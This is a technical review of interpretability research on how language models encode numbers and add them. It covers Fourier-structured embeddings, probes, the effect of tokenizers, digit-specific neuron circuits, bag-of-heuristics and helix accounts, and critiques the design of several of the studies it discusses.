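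In other models, departures from the pattern seem to cause some addition errors. The probe misread four numbers in Llama 3 1B: 0, 4, 977 and 999. After the researchers adjusted those four embeddings to fit the pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended this work to hidden states and concluded that the wave form is almost perfectly universal. They used an improved version of the probe to read numbers in ordinary sentences. It was over 80% accurate at nearly all layers of six models, and most of the exceptions were first or last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others, except the first and last.

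They also ranked the frequencies in the number embeddings of eight models by strength, and all eight had the same 63 at the top. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff with perfect agreement, which makes the figure less striking. Still, there was less agreement across models for other tokens they share.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than universality because all the models belong to the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families and have a separate token for each number from 0 to 999. Štefánik and colleagues excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, so they did not test OLMo 2 32B, the known exception. Their probe also depends on the tokenizer, since its output is one of the thousand values a single token can represent.

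The ten digit embeddings of a single-digit model can't hold the same structure. A list of ten values allows only five periods, from 10 down to 2, so it can't contain 63 frequencies or a cycle of 100 that tracks the tens digit. A probe for remainders after division by 10 couldn't be meaningfully tested either, because each remainder has only one embedding and training the probe would use it. Such a model can represent 347 as a number only in its hidden states, after attention has moved information between the digits.

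### Recovering a long number from its last token

Models with three-digit tokens also have to combine tokens when a number has more than three digits. Štefánik and colleagues tested how much of the number is present at its last token. In a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, their probe recovered the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

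How much of a number can be recovered from the hidden state at its last token depends on the probe. TunedLens, a general tool that translates hidden states into token predictions, recovered number chunks from at most two tokens back, and then only half the time. A better probe might recover more than the wave probe did. The last token also doesn't have to encode the whole number, since attention can fetch the earlier chunks from their own positions.

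Fu and colleagues read the remainders of numbers up to 999,999 from a middle layer's hidden state at the last token. For Llama 3 8B, the scores were 99.1% for division by 10, 98.5% for 100 and 92.1% for 1,000. These scores may not show that the hidden state includes digits from the earlier token, because the last token alone is usually enough to give the remainder. In 123|456, for example, the last token is itself the remainder after division by 1,000. A digit from the first token is needed only when the last group is short, as in 123|45.

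If the test numbers were sampled uniformly from the whole range, about 90% had six digits. A probe that used only the last token's digits could then predict the three remainders with about 100%, 99% and 90% accuracy, close to Llama's scores. GPT-2's score of 98.1% for division by 1,000 is better evidence that the model combines information across tokens, because its irregular tokenizer can leave a very short last token, as in 225|1.

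### Separate digits under both kinds of tokenizer

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) compared Llama 3 8B, which has three-digit tokens, with Mistral 7B, which has single-digit tokens. They gave each model numbers up to 2,000 and read the hidden state at the last token.

The circular probe maps the hidden state to a point on a plane and reads a digit from the point's angle. The ten digits lie 36 degrees apart, so a 7 corresponds to 252 degrees. Each place value has its own probe. Averaged over layers from the third onward, the probes read every digit correctly for 91% of new numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In Mistral's best layer, they read all 200 test numbers correctly. Accuracy was low in the earliest layers, where the last token has not yet received enough information from the tokens before it.

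The same method usually got at most 20% of numbers right when used to read digits in other bases. Base 5 did better, though still much worse than base 10. Closer spacing is unlikely to explain the poor results in bases like 9 and 11, because their digits would be about as far apart on a circle as decimal digits. The probes also failed to read the whole number from a single angle, but this is less informative because 2,000 numbers on one circle are only 0.18 degrees apart.

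Llama 3 therefore represents decimal digits separately even though its tokenizer encodes numbers such as 375 as single tokens. The errors it made when adding several numbers fit this account, since most were multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong and the rest right.

Levy and Geva also edited the digit representation in Llama 3 to test whether the output would change to match. They gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the part of the hidden state that encoded one digit, which should move that digit halfway around the circle and turn 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 1% for an edit based on a linear representation of the value. The circular representation therefore affects the output, but the model probably also represents the number in other ways. Levy and Geva did not repeat this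 test on Mistral, so they showed that digits can be read from its hidden states but not that the model uses them.

### How single-digit models combine their digits

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) studied Llama 2 and Mistral, which both split numbers into single digits, in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They trained linear probes to estimate the logarithm of a number's value and found that the models build up a running value digit by digit. For example, at the 3 in 12345678, a probe can recover a value of about 123.

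At every layer, fewer than half of these estimates fell within 1% of the true value, and accuracy declined as numbers got longer. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the estimate mainly reflected how many digits the number had, and later layers refined it.

Kadlčík and colleagues present their results as contradicting the claim that models encode numbers linearly. But they studied the embeddings of models with a thousand number tokens, while Zhu and colleagues studied the hidden states of models with ten. A model can also encode a number's approximate size linearly and its exact digits circularly.

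*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence against a purely linear representation in models that tokenize each digit separately. It reports that linear probes did poorly on Gemma's hidden states, while other probes recovered Gemma's answers from deeper layers. The paper confirms these findings on Phi-3, which it describes as having a different tokenization scheme. However, the Phi-3 result probably doesn't show whether the findings hold for multi-digit tokens, because token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* show that the closely related Phi-3.5 uses one more token for two-digit numbers than for one-digit numbers, as Gemma does.

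Zhu and colleagues used interchange interventions on Mistral to test whether the running value matters for addition. While the model computed 5678 + 1234 = 6912, they replaced the layer 8 hidden state at one digit of 5678 with the state from the same position in 9999.

| Digit replaced | Model's answer | Equivalent first operand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 |
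| 8 | 6913 | 5679 |

Each replacement changed only its own digit. After the replacement at the last position, the model behaved as if only the 8 had become a 9. The new hidden state there contained a readable value of about 9999, but the answer would have been 11233 if the model had used that value.

This also limits what we can conclude from the digits that Levy and Geva read at Mistral's last token. The complete number is present there, but by layer 8 Mistral seems to take each digit from that digit's own position when it adds. Zhu and colleagues could not explain why replacing the last digit in early layers had a larger effect than this account predicts.

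Other features of hidden states depend less on the tokenizer than we might expect. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli measured the distances between the hidden states of nearby numbers in six models. The distances tracked the difference between the numbers' logarithms, with extra jumps at 10 and 100, where numbers gain a digit. An additional token can't be the whole cause of these jumps, because they also appear in Llama 3, which encodes each number on either side of these boundaries as a single token.

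The results at 100 don't clearly support Cacioli's suggestion that a change in token count makes the jump larger. Including a jump in the model of the distances raised its rank correlation with the measured distances by 0.32 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The gain was smaller for three of the four models that tokenize each digit separately (0.28 for Gemma, 0.27 for Mistral and 0.16 for Qwen) and larger for the fourth, Phi-3.5 (0.48).

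The tokenizer affects hidden states more clearly when a model is about to write an answer. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues probed hidden states for the three digits of a sum just before the model produced its first answer token. All three were readable in Llama 3, which has to write them as one token. In Gemma and Mistral, only the hundreds digit was readable with high accuracy. The tens digit was less readable, and probe accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24% at every layer.

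## How the tokenizer changes what a model learns from addition

Pretrained language models learn to encode a number's last digit just by reading text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues also tested whether models can learn this from addition problems alone, and found that it depends on the tokenizer. Models that added long numbers in three-digit chunks arranged their number embeddings by last digit, but models that read and wrote every number as a single token did not.

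The models were transformers with about 300 million parameters, trained from random weights only on problems of the form a + b = c. Each run processed 3 billion tokens, and the models were trained to predict only the answer tokens. Fu and colleagues used two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights: AdamW, the usual choice for language models, and the newer Muon. They ran each optimizer with two random seeds.

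### Three-digit chunks and single-token sums

In the nine-digit task, operands had one to nine digits, with each length equally common, and the tokenizer split them into chunks of up to three digits. The three-digit task consisted of all pairs of numbers that sum to at most 999, so each operand and sum was a single token.

| | Nine-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | One to four | One |
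| Different problems | Practically unlimited | About 500,000 |
| Passes through the problems | Less than one | About 1,000 |
| Accuracy on new problems | Nearly perfect | Depends on optimizer and seed |
| Probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 | Nearly perfect | Near chance |
| Last digit read from an angle | 84% | 11% |

The last row comes from a circular probe like the one Levy and Geva used. Guessing would score 10%.

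Both optimizers produced the same sharp Fourier spikes in nine-digit addition, but the spikes differed between runs in three-digit addition. Under Muon, they appeared at periods unrelated to 2, 5 and 10. One AdamW run grokked, meaning that it first memorized its training problems and began to solve new ones much later, after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, or at least 500 passes through the training problems. The other AdamW run never fully learned its training problems and stayed at chance on new ones.

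Fu and colleagues then changed only the tokenizer. On six-digit addition, a three-digit tokenizer produced spikes and readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10, while a tokenizer that gave each number of up to six digits its own token produced neither.

### How chunked sums could shape the embeddings

The proposed explanation starts from the fact that, when chunks are aligned, every answer token is a sum that wraps around to 0 at 1000. In 123|457 + 456|768 = 580|225, for example, the last chunks add to 1225, so the model has to write 225.

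To write 225, the model must score that token higher than any other. The score is the dot product of the final hidden state and the token's output vector. In these models the input and output embeddings are tied, so the output vector for 225 is also its input embedding. Learning to score wrapped sums correctly therefore changes the number embeddings directly.

Waves whose periods divide 1000 are well suited to this task. On a wave with period 10, the angles for 457 and 768 add up to the angle for 1225, which is also the angle for 225 because both numbers end in 5. A wave with period 7 would point to the wrong tokens, because 1225 is divisible by 7 while 225 leaves a remainder of 1. Fu and colleagues argue that the wrapping pushes the embeddings toward these periods, which include 2, 5 and 10.

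A sum that fits in a single token never wraps around, so 457 + 312 = 769 holds in ordinary addition, addition modulo 1000 and addition modulo 1111. The training data therefore doesn't favor one set of periods, and each training run can learn a different set.

This explains why waves would help with chunked sums, but not why their periods should be 2, 5 and 10. A wave that completes 137 cycles every 1,000 numbers handles the wrapping just as well, because it also returns to its starting point after 1,000 steps, but it has no power at period 10 or its fractions. Fu and colleagues describe a pressure toward high Φ_1000, the total power at period 1000 and its fractions. Those are the only possible periods in a table of exactly 1,000 numbers, so Φ_1000 is above zero for any set of embeddings that aren't all identical, and a high value doesn't imply power at period 10.

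The explanation also assumes that the chunks are aligned. Fu and colleagues compare the three-digit tokenizer in their six-digit experiment to Llama 3's, which groups digits from the left. They don't say whether they changed the direction. If they also grouped from the left, the chunks would line up in fewer than a third of the problems, and the models would often have to take chunks apart and regroup their digits. This could favor embeddings that reveal the last digit, even if the number 1000 played no special role.

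### When the modulus is explicit

The best-known case of a network learning waves from arithmetic is addition modulo a prime such as 113. Every operand and answer is a single token from 0 to 112, and sums wrap at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) summarizes Nanda and colleagues' 2023 analysis of small transformers trained on this task. The networks used three to eight frequencies. For each frequency, the embeddings placed the numbers on a circle, and the network added the operands' angles.

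This supports the idea that wrapping matters. The training sets in such experiments are small. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), for example, uses about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs. A network can therefore learn circular embeddings even when each number is a single token and it trains repeatedly on a small set of problems.

Work on modular arithmetic also suggests a different reading of the three-digit runs. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that, for multiplication modulo a prime, about 80% of random seeds led to the same mechanism but with different frequencies. A model can therefore have a working mechanism even if its peaks change from seed to seed. The three-digit models may also have learned circles, with periods that probes for division by 2, 5 and 10 can't detect.

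Tied embeddings may not be essential either. McCracken and colleagues describe modular addition with separate input and output weights. The input weights still follow waves, because the network has to encode the operands as well as score the answer. Fu and colleagues could test how much tying matters by repeating nine-digit addition with separate input and output embeddings.

### What else differs between the runs

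The nine-digit and three-digit models differ in how many distinct problems they train on, as well as in whether their sums wrap. At about nine tokens per problem, a nine-digit run covers more than 300 million problems, few of them repeated. The three-digit task has only about 500,000 problems, which a network of this size can memorize. The nine-digit models may have developed useful embeddings because they could not memorize their problems and had to learn a general method.

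The nine-digit models also learned to add, while at least one of the three-digit models did not. There is no reason to expect a model that has not learned to add to have embeddings that help with addition. The AdamW run that grokked is therefore the most informative three-digit run, because it solved new problems while its probes were still near chance, but it is only one run.

An earlier experiment by Tianyi Zhou, Fu and two colleagues supports the same conclusion. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), they trained the GPT-2-XL architecture from random weights on sums in which every number was one token. The model reached 94.44% accuracy on new problems without any spikes at short periods in its embeddings, and its wrong answers were often off by one. So a model can learn most of single-token addition without these spikes, though a pretrained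 version of the same model reached 99.74% after fine-tuning.

The six-digit experiment removes the difference in problems but introduces a large difference in vocabulary size. Giving every number of up to six digits its own token requires a million tokens, compared with about a thousand for three-digit chunks. A sum of two six-digit numbers also contains half as many number tokens when each number is a single token, so on the same problems an average token would appear roughly 2,000 times less often. If each embedding has 1,024 entries, as in the other models, the embedding table alone has about a billion parameters, while the rest of the network has 189 million. Poorly trained embeddings could explain the missing structure, and Fu and colleagues don't report how well this model added.

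The small number of seeds matters less for nine-digit addition, where the runs agreed, than for three-digit addition, where four runs are too few to show how often grokking or any particular set of frequencies occurs. Fu and colleagues don't mention repeated runs for the six-digit comparison or the experiments with other bases.

A cleaner test would keep the three-digit vocabulary and single-token answers but drop the thousands digit, so that sums wrap around at 1,000 and 457 + 768 gives 225. The number of training problems could stay at 500,000. If the embeddings then became separable by last digit, wrapping would be the cause. If they formed circles with arbitrary periods, as they do modulo 113, wrapping would explain the circles but not the bias toward periods of 2, 5 and 10.

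### Bases 10, 15 and 16

Fu and colleagues also trained models on six-digit addition with numbers written in base 10, 15 or 16. The probes could recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the probes performed at chance and the Fourier peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies.

The base-15 result is strong evidence that the structure comes from the arithmetic. The model had never seen human text, where round decimal numbers are especially common, and the readable remainders changed with the base.

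Fu and colleagues explain the failure in base 16 with the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number is the product of two factors with no common divisor above 1, the remainders after division by the two factors determine the remainder after division by the number itself. Since 10 = 2 × 5, a model can find the last digit of 7 + 8 in two independent steps. The sum is odd, because one operand is odd and the other even. It is also divisible by 5, because the operands leave remainders of 2 and 3. The only digit that fits both is 5. No such split exists for 16 = 2⁴. The numbers 1 and 9, for example, leave the same remainder after division by 2, 4 and 8. On this account, the base-16 model has too little incentive to learn the remainders for 2, 4 and 8.

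The theorem shows that the problem can't be split into independent parts, but these remainders still give useful partial information in base 16. For example, whether a sum is odd depends only on whether its operands are odd, and knowing the sum's parity rules out half of the possible answers.

The argument has a bigger problem if the models worked on chunks of three digits. Fu and colleagues don't give the chunk size for this experiment, but three is likely, because a probe for division by 10 can't be tested on only ten digit embeddings. The relevant moduli are then the cubes of the bases:

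| Base | Values per three-digit chunk | Independent factors | Readable remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 8 and 125 | 2, 5, 10 |
| 15 | 3,375 | 27 and 125 | 3, 5, 15 |
| 16 | 4,096 | None | None |

For base 10, the theorem splits 1,000 only into 8 and 125. Like 4,096, 8 is a power of two. If a power of two gives a model no incentive to learn whether numbers are odd or even, the base-10 model shouldn't have learned it either. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't have learned remainders after division by 5, because 125 is a power of 5.

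Experiments on modular addition also show that networks don't need a modulus with suitable factors. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli that included primes, other composite numbers and powers of two such as 64 and 256. The networks learned waves for all of them, and the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus. Here is a simplified version of how such a network scores a possible answer k to a + b modulo n:

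```
score(k) = sum over frequencies f of cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n)
```

Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. At any other k, some are usually lower, so a few randomly chosen frequencies are enough to make the correct answer stand out. A network with such frequencies can add modulo 4,096 even though a linear probe can't separate odd numbers from even ones.

McCracken and colleagues expected networks to follow the Chinese remainder theorem exactly when the modulus allowed it. When the modulus was 66 (2 × 3 × 11), the networks preferred frequencies that correspond to exact remainders. For example, one neuron's activation repeated every six numbers. But networks often learned just one such frequency, along with others that matched no exact remainder, and neurons using either kind of frequency behaved much the same way.

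The base-16 model may therefore have learned a different set of waves instead of failing to learn any. Its arbitrary Fourier peaks fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that never learned to add, and Fu and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy. Vocabulary size is a less likely cause, because base 15 needs nearly as many tokens as base 16.

Three bases are also too few to identify which property matters. Bases 10 and 15 are both divisible by 5 and base 16 is not, so divisibility by 5 could also explain the result. Testing bases 14 and 25 would separate the two explanations, because under the Chinese remainder account, remainders should be readable in base 14 (2 × 7) but not in base 25 (5²).

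### Learning remainders from text

Language pretraining can make remainders readable from a model's embeddings even when the model sees no arithmetic. Fu and colleagues divided ordinary text into segments with at most one number token each and blocked attention between segments. The model could never relate one number to another, but its embeddings still contained some information about last digits. The probe for the remainder after division by 10 had a Cohen's κ of 45%. It scored 53% with up to two numbers per segment, 77% with up to eight, and 85% with ordinary training.

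A model can thus learn something about a number's last digit from the surrounding words alone, without needing answers that wrap at 1000, and it can learn more from other numbers nearby. Tokenization therefore matters less for pretrained models than the addition experiments might suggest. Llama 3, for example, writes each sum below 1,000 as a single token, yet the last digit can be recovered almost perfectly from its embeddings.

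Structure learned from text can also help with single-token addition. When Tianyi Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller GPT-2 architecture from random weights, it solved 53.95% of new problems. With number embeddings copied from the pretrained model and kept fixed, it solved 100% with all five random seeds. Pretrained embeddings also encode the approximate size of numbers, so the gain may not come from the periodic structure alone. Still, the gain shows that a model can benefit from embeddings that training on the task alone doesn't produce.

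### A single-digit version

The addition experiments compare three-digit chunks with whole-number tokens, so they don't cover models that process one digit at a time. Single-digit sums also wrap, but at 10 instead of 1000, and with tied embeddings the proposed pressure would act on just ten vectors. If wrapping is what matters, a single-digit model should arrange its digits in a circle, with 9 next to 0. With so few tokens, each would also appear in a very large number of examples, which would remove the main weakness of the six-digit comparison.

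The analysis would have to change, though, because ten embeddings allow so few periods that power at 10, 5 and 2 is not by itself evidence of structure. Researchers would have to compare the strength of the periods, look at how the digits are arranged, or probe the hidden states for remainders of the whole number. A run with two-digit chunks would also be useful, because its hundred number embeddings are enough for the original probes.

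It is unclear whether anyone has run this exact experiment, but some published work comes close. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) trained a transformer with only 57 parameters to add ten-digit numbers one digit at a time, starting with the last digit. The model uses tied embeddings and solved all 10,010 test problems. Its design places the ten digits at equal intervals on a circle, and training sets the size of the interval. Neighboring digits would have to be 36 degrees apart to go all the way around. In the trained model they are about 7.7 degrees apart, so the ten digits lie on an arc of 69 degrees with 0 and 9 at opposite ends.

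Wrapped sums and tied embeddings were therefore not enough to close the circle in this model. The model is an extreme case, since its embeddings have only two dimensions and some of its weights serve three purposes, so a larger network might behave differently.

Multiplication gives a result closer to the prediction. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres et al., 2025) compared two small transformers trained to multiply four-digit numbers using single-digit tokens. The one trained only on problems and answers solved fewer than 1% of the problems. The other also trained on intermediate steps, which were gradually removed during training, and solved every problem.

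In the successful model's final layer, the ten digits formed the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits lay on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other, and digits that differ by 5 faced each other. A digit's position therefore encoded its remainders after division by 2 and by 5, which together identify the digit, by the Chinese remainder theorem. The failed model showed no clear pattern.

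Both of these models used the same tokens and wrote products whose digits wrap at 10, but only the one that learned the task developed the structure, so wrapping alone did not produce it. The same could be true of addition, so future comparisons of tokenizers should include only models that have learned to add.

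## Circuits in models that produce a multi-digit answer as one token

Pretrained models such as Llama 3 8B add numbers below 1,000 almost perfectly and output each sum as a single token. They therefore have to compute the hundreds, tens and units in the same forward pass. *The Lookahead Limitation* showed that probes can read all three digits from Llama 3's hidden states just before it answers. Testing whether the model uses those digits requires interventions.

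### Replacing one digit of a sum

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) proposed that models have a separate circuit of MLP neurons for each digit position. They tested this with interchange interventions. In their example, they first run the model on a source problem, 261 + 512 = 773, and record the activations of the neurons thought to handle the units digit. They then run it on a base problem, 347 + 231 = 578, and insert the recorded activations at the last input token, leaving all other neurons alone. The model should answer 573 if these neurons control only the units digit, since the 57 comes from the base sum and the 3 from the source sum, and 773 if they control the whole sum.

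In the illustration, both sums have a 7 in the tens place, so swapping the tens neurons would have no visible effect. The actual test avoided this by using base and source pairs that shared one operand, differed in every digit of the other, and had no carry in any column. For example, the base could be 347 + 231 = 578 and the source 347 + 512 = 859. These sums differ in every digit, so their digits can be combined in eight ways (578, 579, 558, 878, 559, 879, 858 and 859), each of which is a different token.

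### Choosing the neurons

To find the neurons for each position, Baeumel and colleagues ran the models on 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, again without carries. They grouped the problems by the pair of digits in one position. For the units position, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 belong to the same group, 7 and 1. A neuron's Fisher score measures how much its activation differs between groups, compared with how much it varies within them:

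```
F = [sum over groups c of n_c · (μ_c − μ)²] / [sum over groups c of n_c · σ_c²]
```

Here n_c is the number of problems in group c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation in that group, and μ is its overall mean. The digit pair accounts for a share F/(1 + F) of the neuron's variance, so a score of 0.5 means it accounts for one third of the variance and a score of 1 means one half. With 1,000 problems and 55 possible pairs of units digits, a neuron unrelated to the units would score about 0.06 by chance.

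Baeumel and colleagues tried seven thresholds between 0.4 and 1.0 and reported the best one for each circuit. In Llama 3 8B, the best thresholds for addition were 0.6 for units, 0.5 for tens and 0.9 for hundreds. So a neuron could qualify for the tens circuit even if two thirds of its variance came from something other than the tens digits.

They searched only the layers after the operands reach the last token. To find these layers, they replaced the output of one attention module at a time and checked whether the model switched to the source answer. In Llama 3 8B, information about the second operand arrives at layer 15 and about the first at layer 16. The swaps covered the layers from there to layer 24, and extending them to layer 28 made no significant difference. For addition, they used layers 39 to 56 in Llama 3 70B and 17 to 30 in OLMo 2 7B.

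In the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B, 60.3% of MLP neurons belong to a digit circuit, or about 8,600 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer.

The circuits for different positions share few neurons, less than 2% at thresholds of 0.7 or more, but this is weak evidence that the circuits are separate, because the score itself limits the overlap. The digits in different positions vary independently in these problems, so the shares of a neuron's variance that they explain can't add up to more than 100%. For a neuron to pass a threshold of 0.7 for two positions, the digit in each position would have to explain at least 41% of its variance.

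### How often the intended digit changed

The interventions are better evidence. The table gives the addition results for 200 pairs per model that differed in the second operand, with changes in probability in percentage points.

| Model | Digit replaced | Original sum's probability | Intended sum's probability | Answer changed to intended sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Units | −78.9 | +30.9 | 51% |
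| Llama 3 8B | Tens | −57.3 | +22.8 | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | Hundreds | −77.0 | +45.6 | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Units | −36.9 | +23.2 | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | Tens | −28.7 | +17.7 | 15% |
| Llama 3 70B | Hundreds | −41.4 | +29.7 | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Units | −86.2 | +27.8 | 44% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Tens | −83.2 | +42.6 | 54% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Hundreds | −77.8 | +37.4 | 51.5% |

When the first operand differed instead, the success rates for Llama 3 8B were 42.5%, 38.5% and 58.5%. For subtraction, the rates were 49%, 19.5% and 51% in the same model, at least 53% in OLMo 2 7B, and at most 20.5% in Llama 3 70B.

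These rates are far above chance. In Llama 3 8B, the hundreds swap raised the probability of the intended sum from 0.23% to 45.79%. In every row of the table, the intended sum gained more probability than any other combination of digits. The three circuits serve as controls for one another, because swapping different neurons between the same two runs changes different digits. Levy and Geva's digit edits in the same model succeeded only 10% to 15% of the time.

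But the circuits are not fully independent. When the researchers swapped the units neurons in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original sum fell by 79 percentage points. Only 31 points went to the intended sum. Another 18 went to other combinations of the two sums' digits, and 30 went to outputs that match neither sum in at least one position. If the swap had cleanly replaced one digit, nearly all the probability would have moved to the intended sum.

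In Llama 3 70B, the swaps changed the answer less often but more selectively. The intended sum received 62% to 72% of the probability that the original sum lost, compared with 39% to 59% in the 8B model. The larger model may also get its digits from neurons or layers that the swaps didn't cover.

The circuits are large, and many of the swapped neurons may have been irrelevant, because the Fisher score identifies neurons that vary with a digit whether or not they affect the answer. The experiment shows that each digit's neurons include some that control that digit, but not which ones or how they calculate it.

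### Where the carry goes

Baeumel and colleagues then used source problems with a carry. The base problem was again 347 + 231 = 578, and the source could be 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 gives 2 and a carry of 1. Swapping the units neurons should produce 582 if they transmit the carry, or 572 if they encode only the digit. The probability of answers like 572 rose much more than that of answers like 582. With a source such as 347 + 482 = 829, swapping the tens neurons likewise shifted the answer toward 528 more than toward 628.

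Baeumel and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carries. The results fit this conclusion, but the way they selected neurons made those results likely. None of the problems they used for selection had a carry, so a neuron that becomes active only when there is one would have been inactive and received no useful score. The test therefore shows that the selected neurons don't transmit the carry, but not which neurons do.

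### Digits whose code depends on their neighbors

A later study of Llama 3 8B, *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026), suggests one reason why so many swaps failed. Yan first located the layer at which the last token has all the information the model needs. Replacing that token's hidden state with the state from another problem always produced the other problem's answer at layer 17 or later, but never at earlier layers. Switching off attention from layer 18 onward left accuracy at 99.9% or higher, so the rest of the calculation takes place at the last token's position.

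Yan then edited individual digits at that position. To change 423 into 453, for example, Yan subtracted a vector for "tens digit 2" and added one for "tens digit 5". This worked when the vectors came from sums with the same hundreds digit. Vectors from sums with a different hundreds digit mostly failed, but they worked much better after a rotation fitted to match the two sets of vectors. Random rotations did not help. The model therefore encodes the tens digit differently depending on the hundreds digit, and its encoding of the units digit depends on the tens digit in a similar way.

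In Baeumel and colleagues' pairs, every digit of the source sum differed from the corresponding digit of the base sum. The swapped units activations therefore always came from a run with a different tens digit, and the model may have decoded them incorrectly. This would also explain why hundreds swaps worked best for addition in both Llama models, since the hundreds digit has no higher neighbor. But OLMo 2 and the subtractions in Llama 3 70B don't follow this pattern. Researchers could test the explanation by swapping units neurons between sums that share only their tens digit, such as 578 and 873. If the tens digit matters, these swaps should succeed more often than the original ones.

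### A collection of simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe the same kind of calculation without digit circuits. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four arithmetic operations and concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules that each favor some answers over others.

One example is 226 − 68 = 158. A neuron in Llama 3 8B activates when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the tokens in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, for example by activating when the first operand is even. No single neuron identifies 158, but the model can do so by adding up many such contributions.

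Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by how much the answer changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from another problem. In Llama 3 8B, keeping 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%, in the middle and late layers and setting the rest to their average activation was enough for arithmetic. They matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule. That figure depends on which rules they included, so their tests of removing these neurons are more informative.

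Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In another test, switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of applicable rules. However, the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

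### Adding numbers as angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead describe addition as a rotation. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, the hidden state for a number a combines a straight line with four circles, which together form a generalized helix:

```
h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]
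```

C is a matrix fitted to the model's hidden states. Under the "Clock" algorithm, the model adds the operands' angles on each circle, as small networks do in modular addition, then outputs the number whose angles match the sums. For 7 + 8, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 252 and 288 degrees, which add up to a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two operands to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

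Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a problem with the wrong first operand and replacing the hidden state at that operand's token. Inserting the actual state for the right operand raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while inserting a polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore contains most of the information about the operand that GPT-J needs.

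The evidence for the addition step is less complete. Angles can be added with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the network. The helix for the sum also explained the behavior of Llama 3.1 8B less well than that of the other two models. They think Llama may use additional algorithms, possibly because its MLPs have a different design.

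### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses separate paths to estimate a sum and to determine its last digit. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the MLPs with a more interpretable component and traces how that component's basic units, called features, contribute to an output. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another contains a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which indicates that the sum ends in 5, and together the paths give 95.

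The researchers tested the last-digit path by having Claude complete a literature reference in which it had to infer the year 1995 from the journal's volume number. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. The same feature therefore contributes to sums even when the text doesn't present an addition problem.

A model might also use the approximate path to handle a carry without a separate step. The tens digits of 36 and 59 add up to only 8, but an estimate of 92 makes 95 more plausible than 85. If Llama 3 has a similar path, that path could supply the carry missing from the digit circuits, though Baeumel and colleagues did not test this.

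### How far the accounts agree

| Account | Source | Models | Numbers in main tests | Main causal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit circuits | Baeumel and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B | 100 to 999 | Swapping one digit's neurons gives the intended sum in 15% to 68.5% of additions |
| Heuristics | Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Below 1,000 in Llama 3 8B | Removing a rule's neurons costs 29 points on problems it covers |
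| Helix and Clock | Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 99 | In GPT-J, a fitted helix has 86% of the effect of the full operand state |
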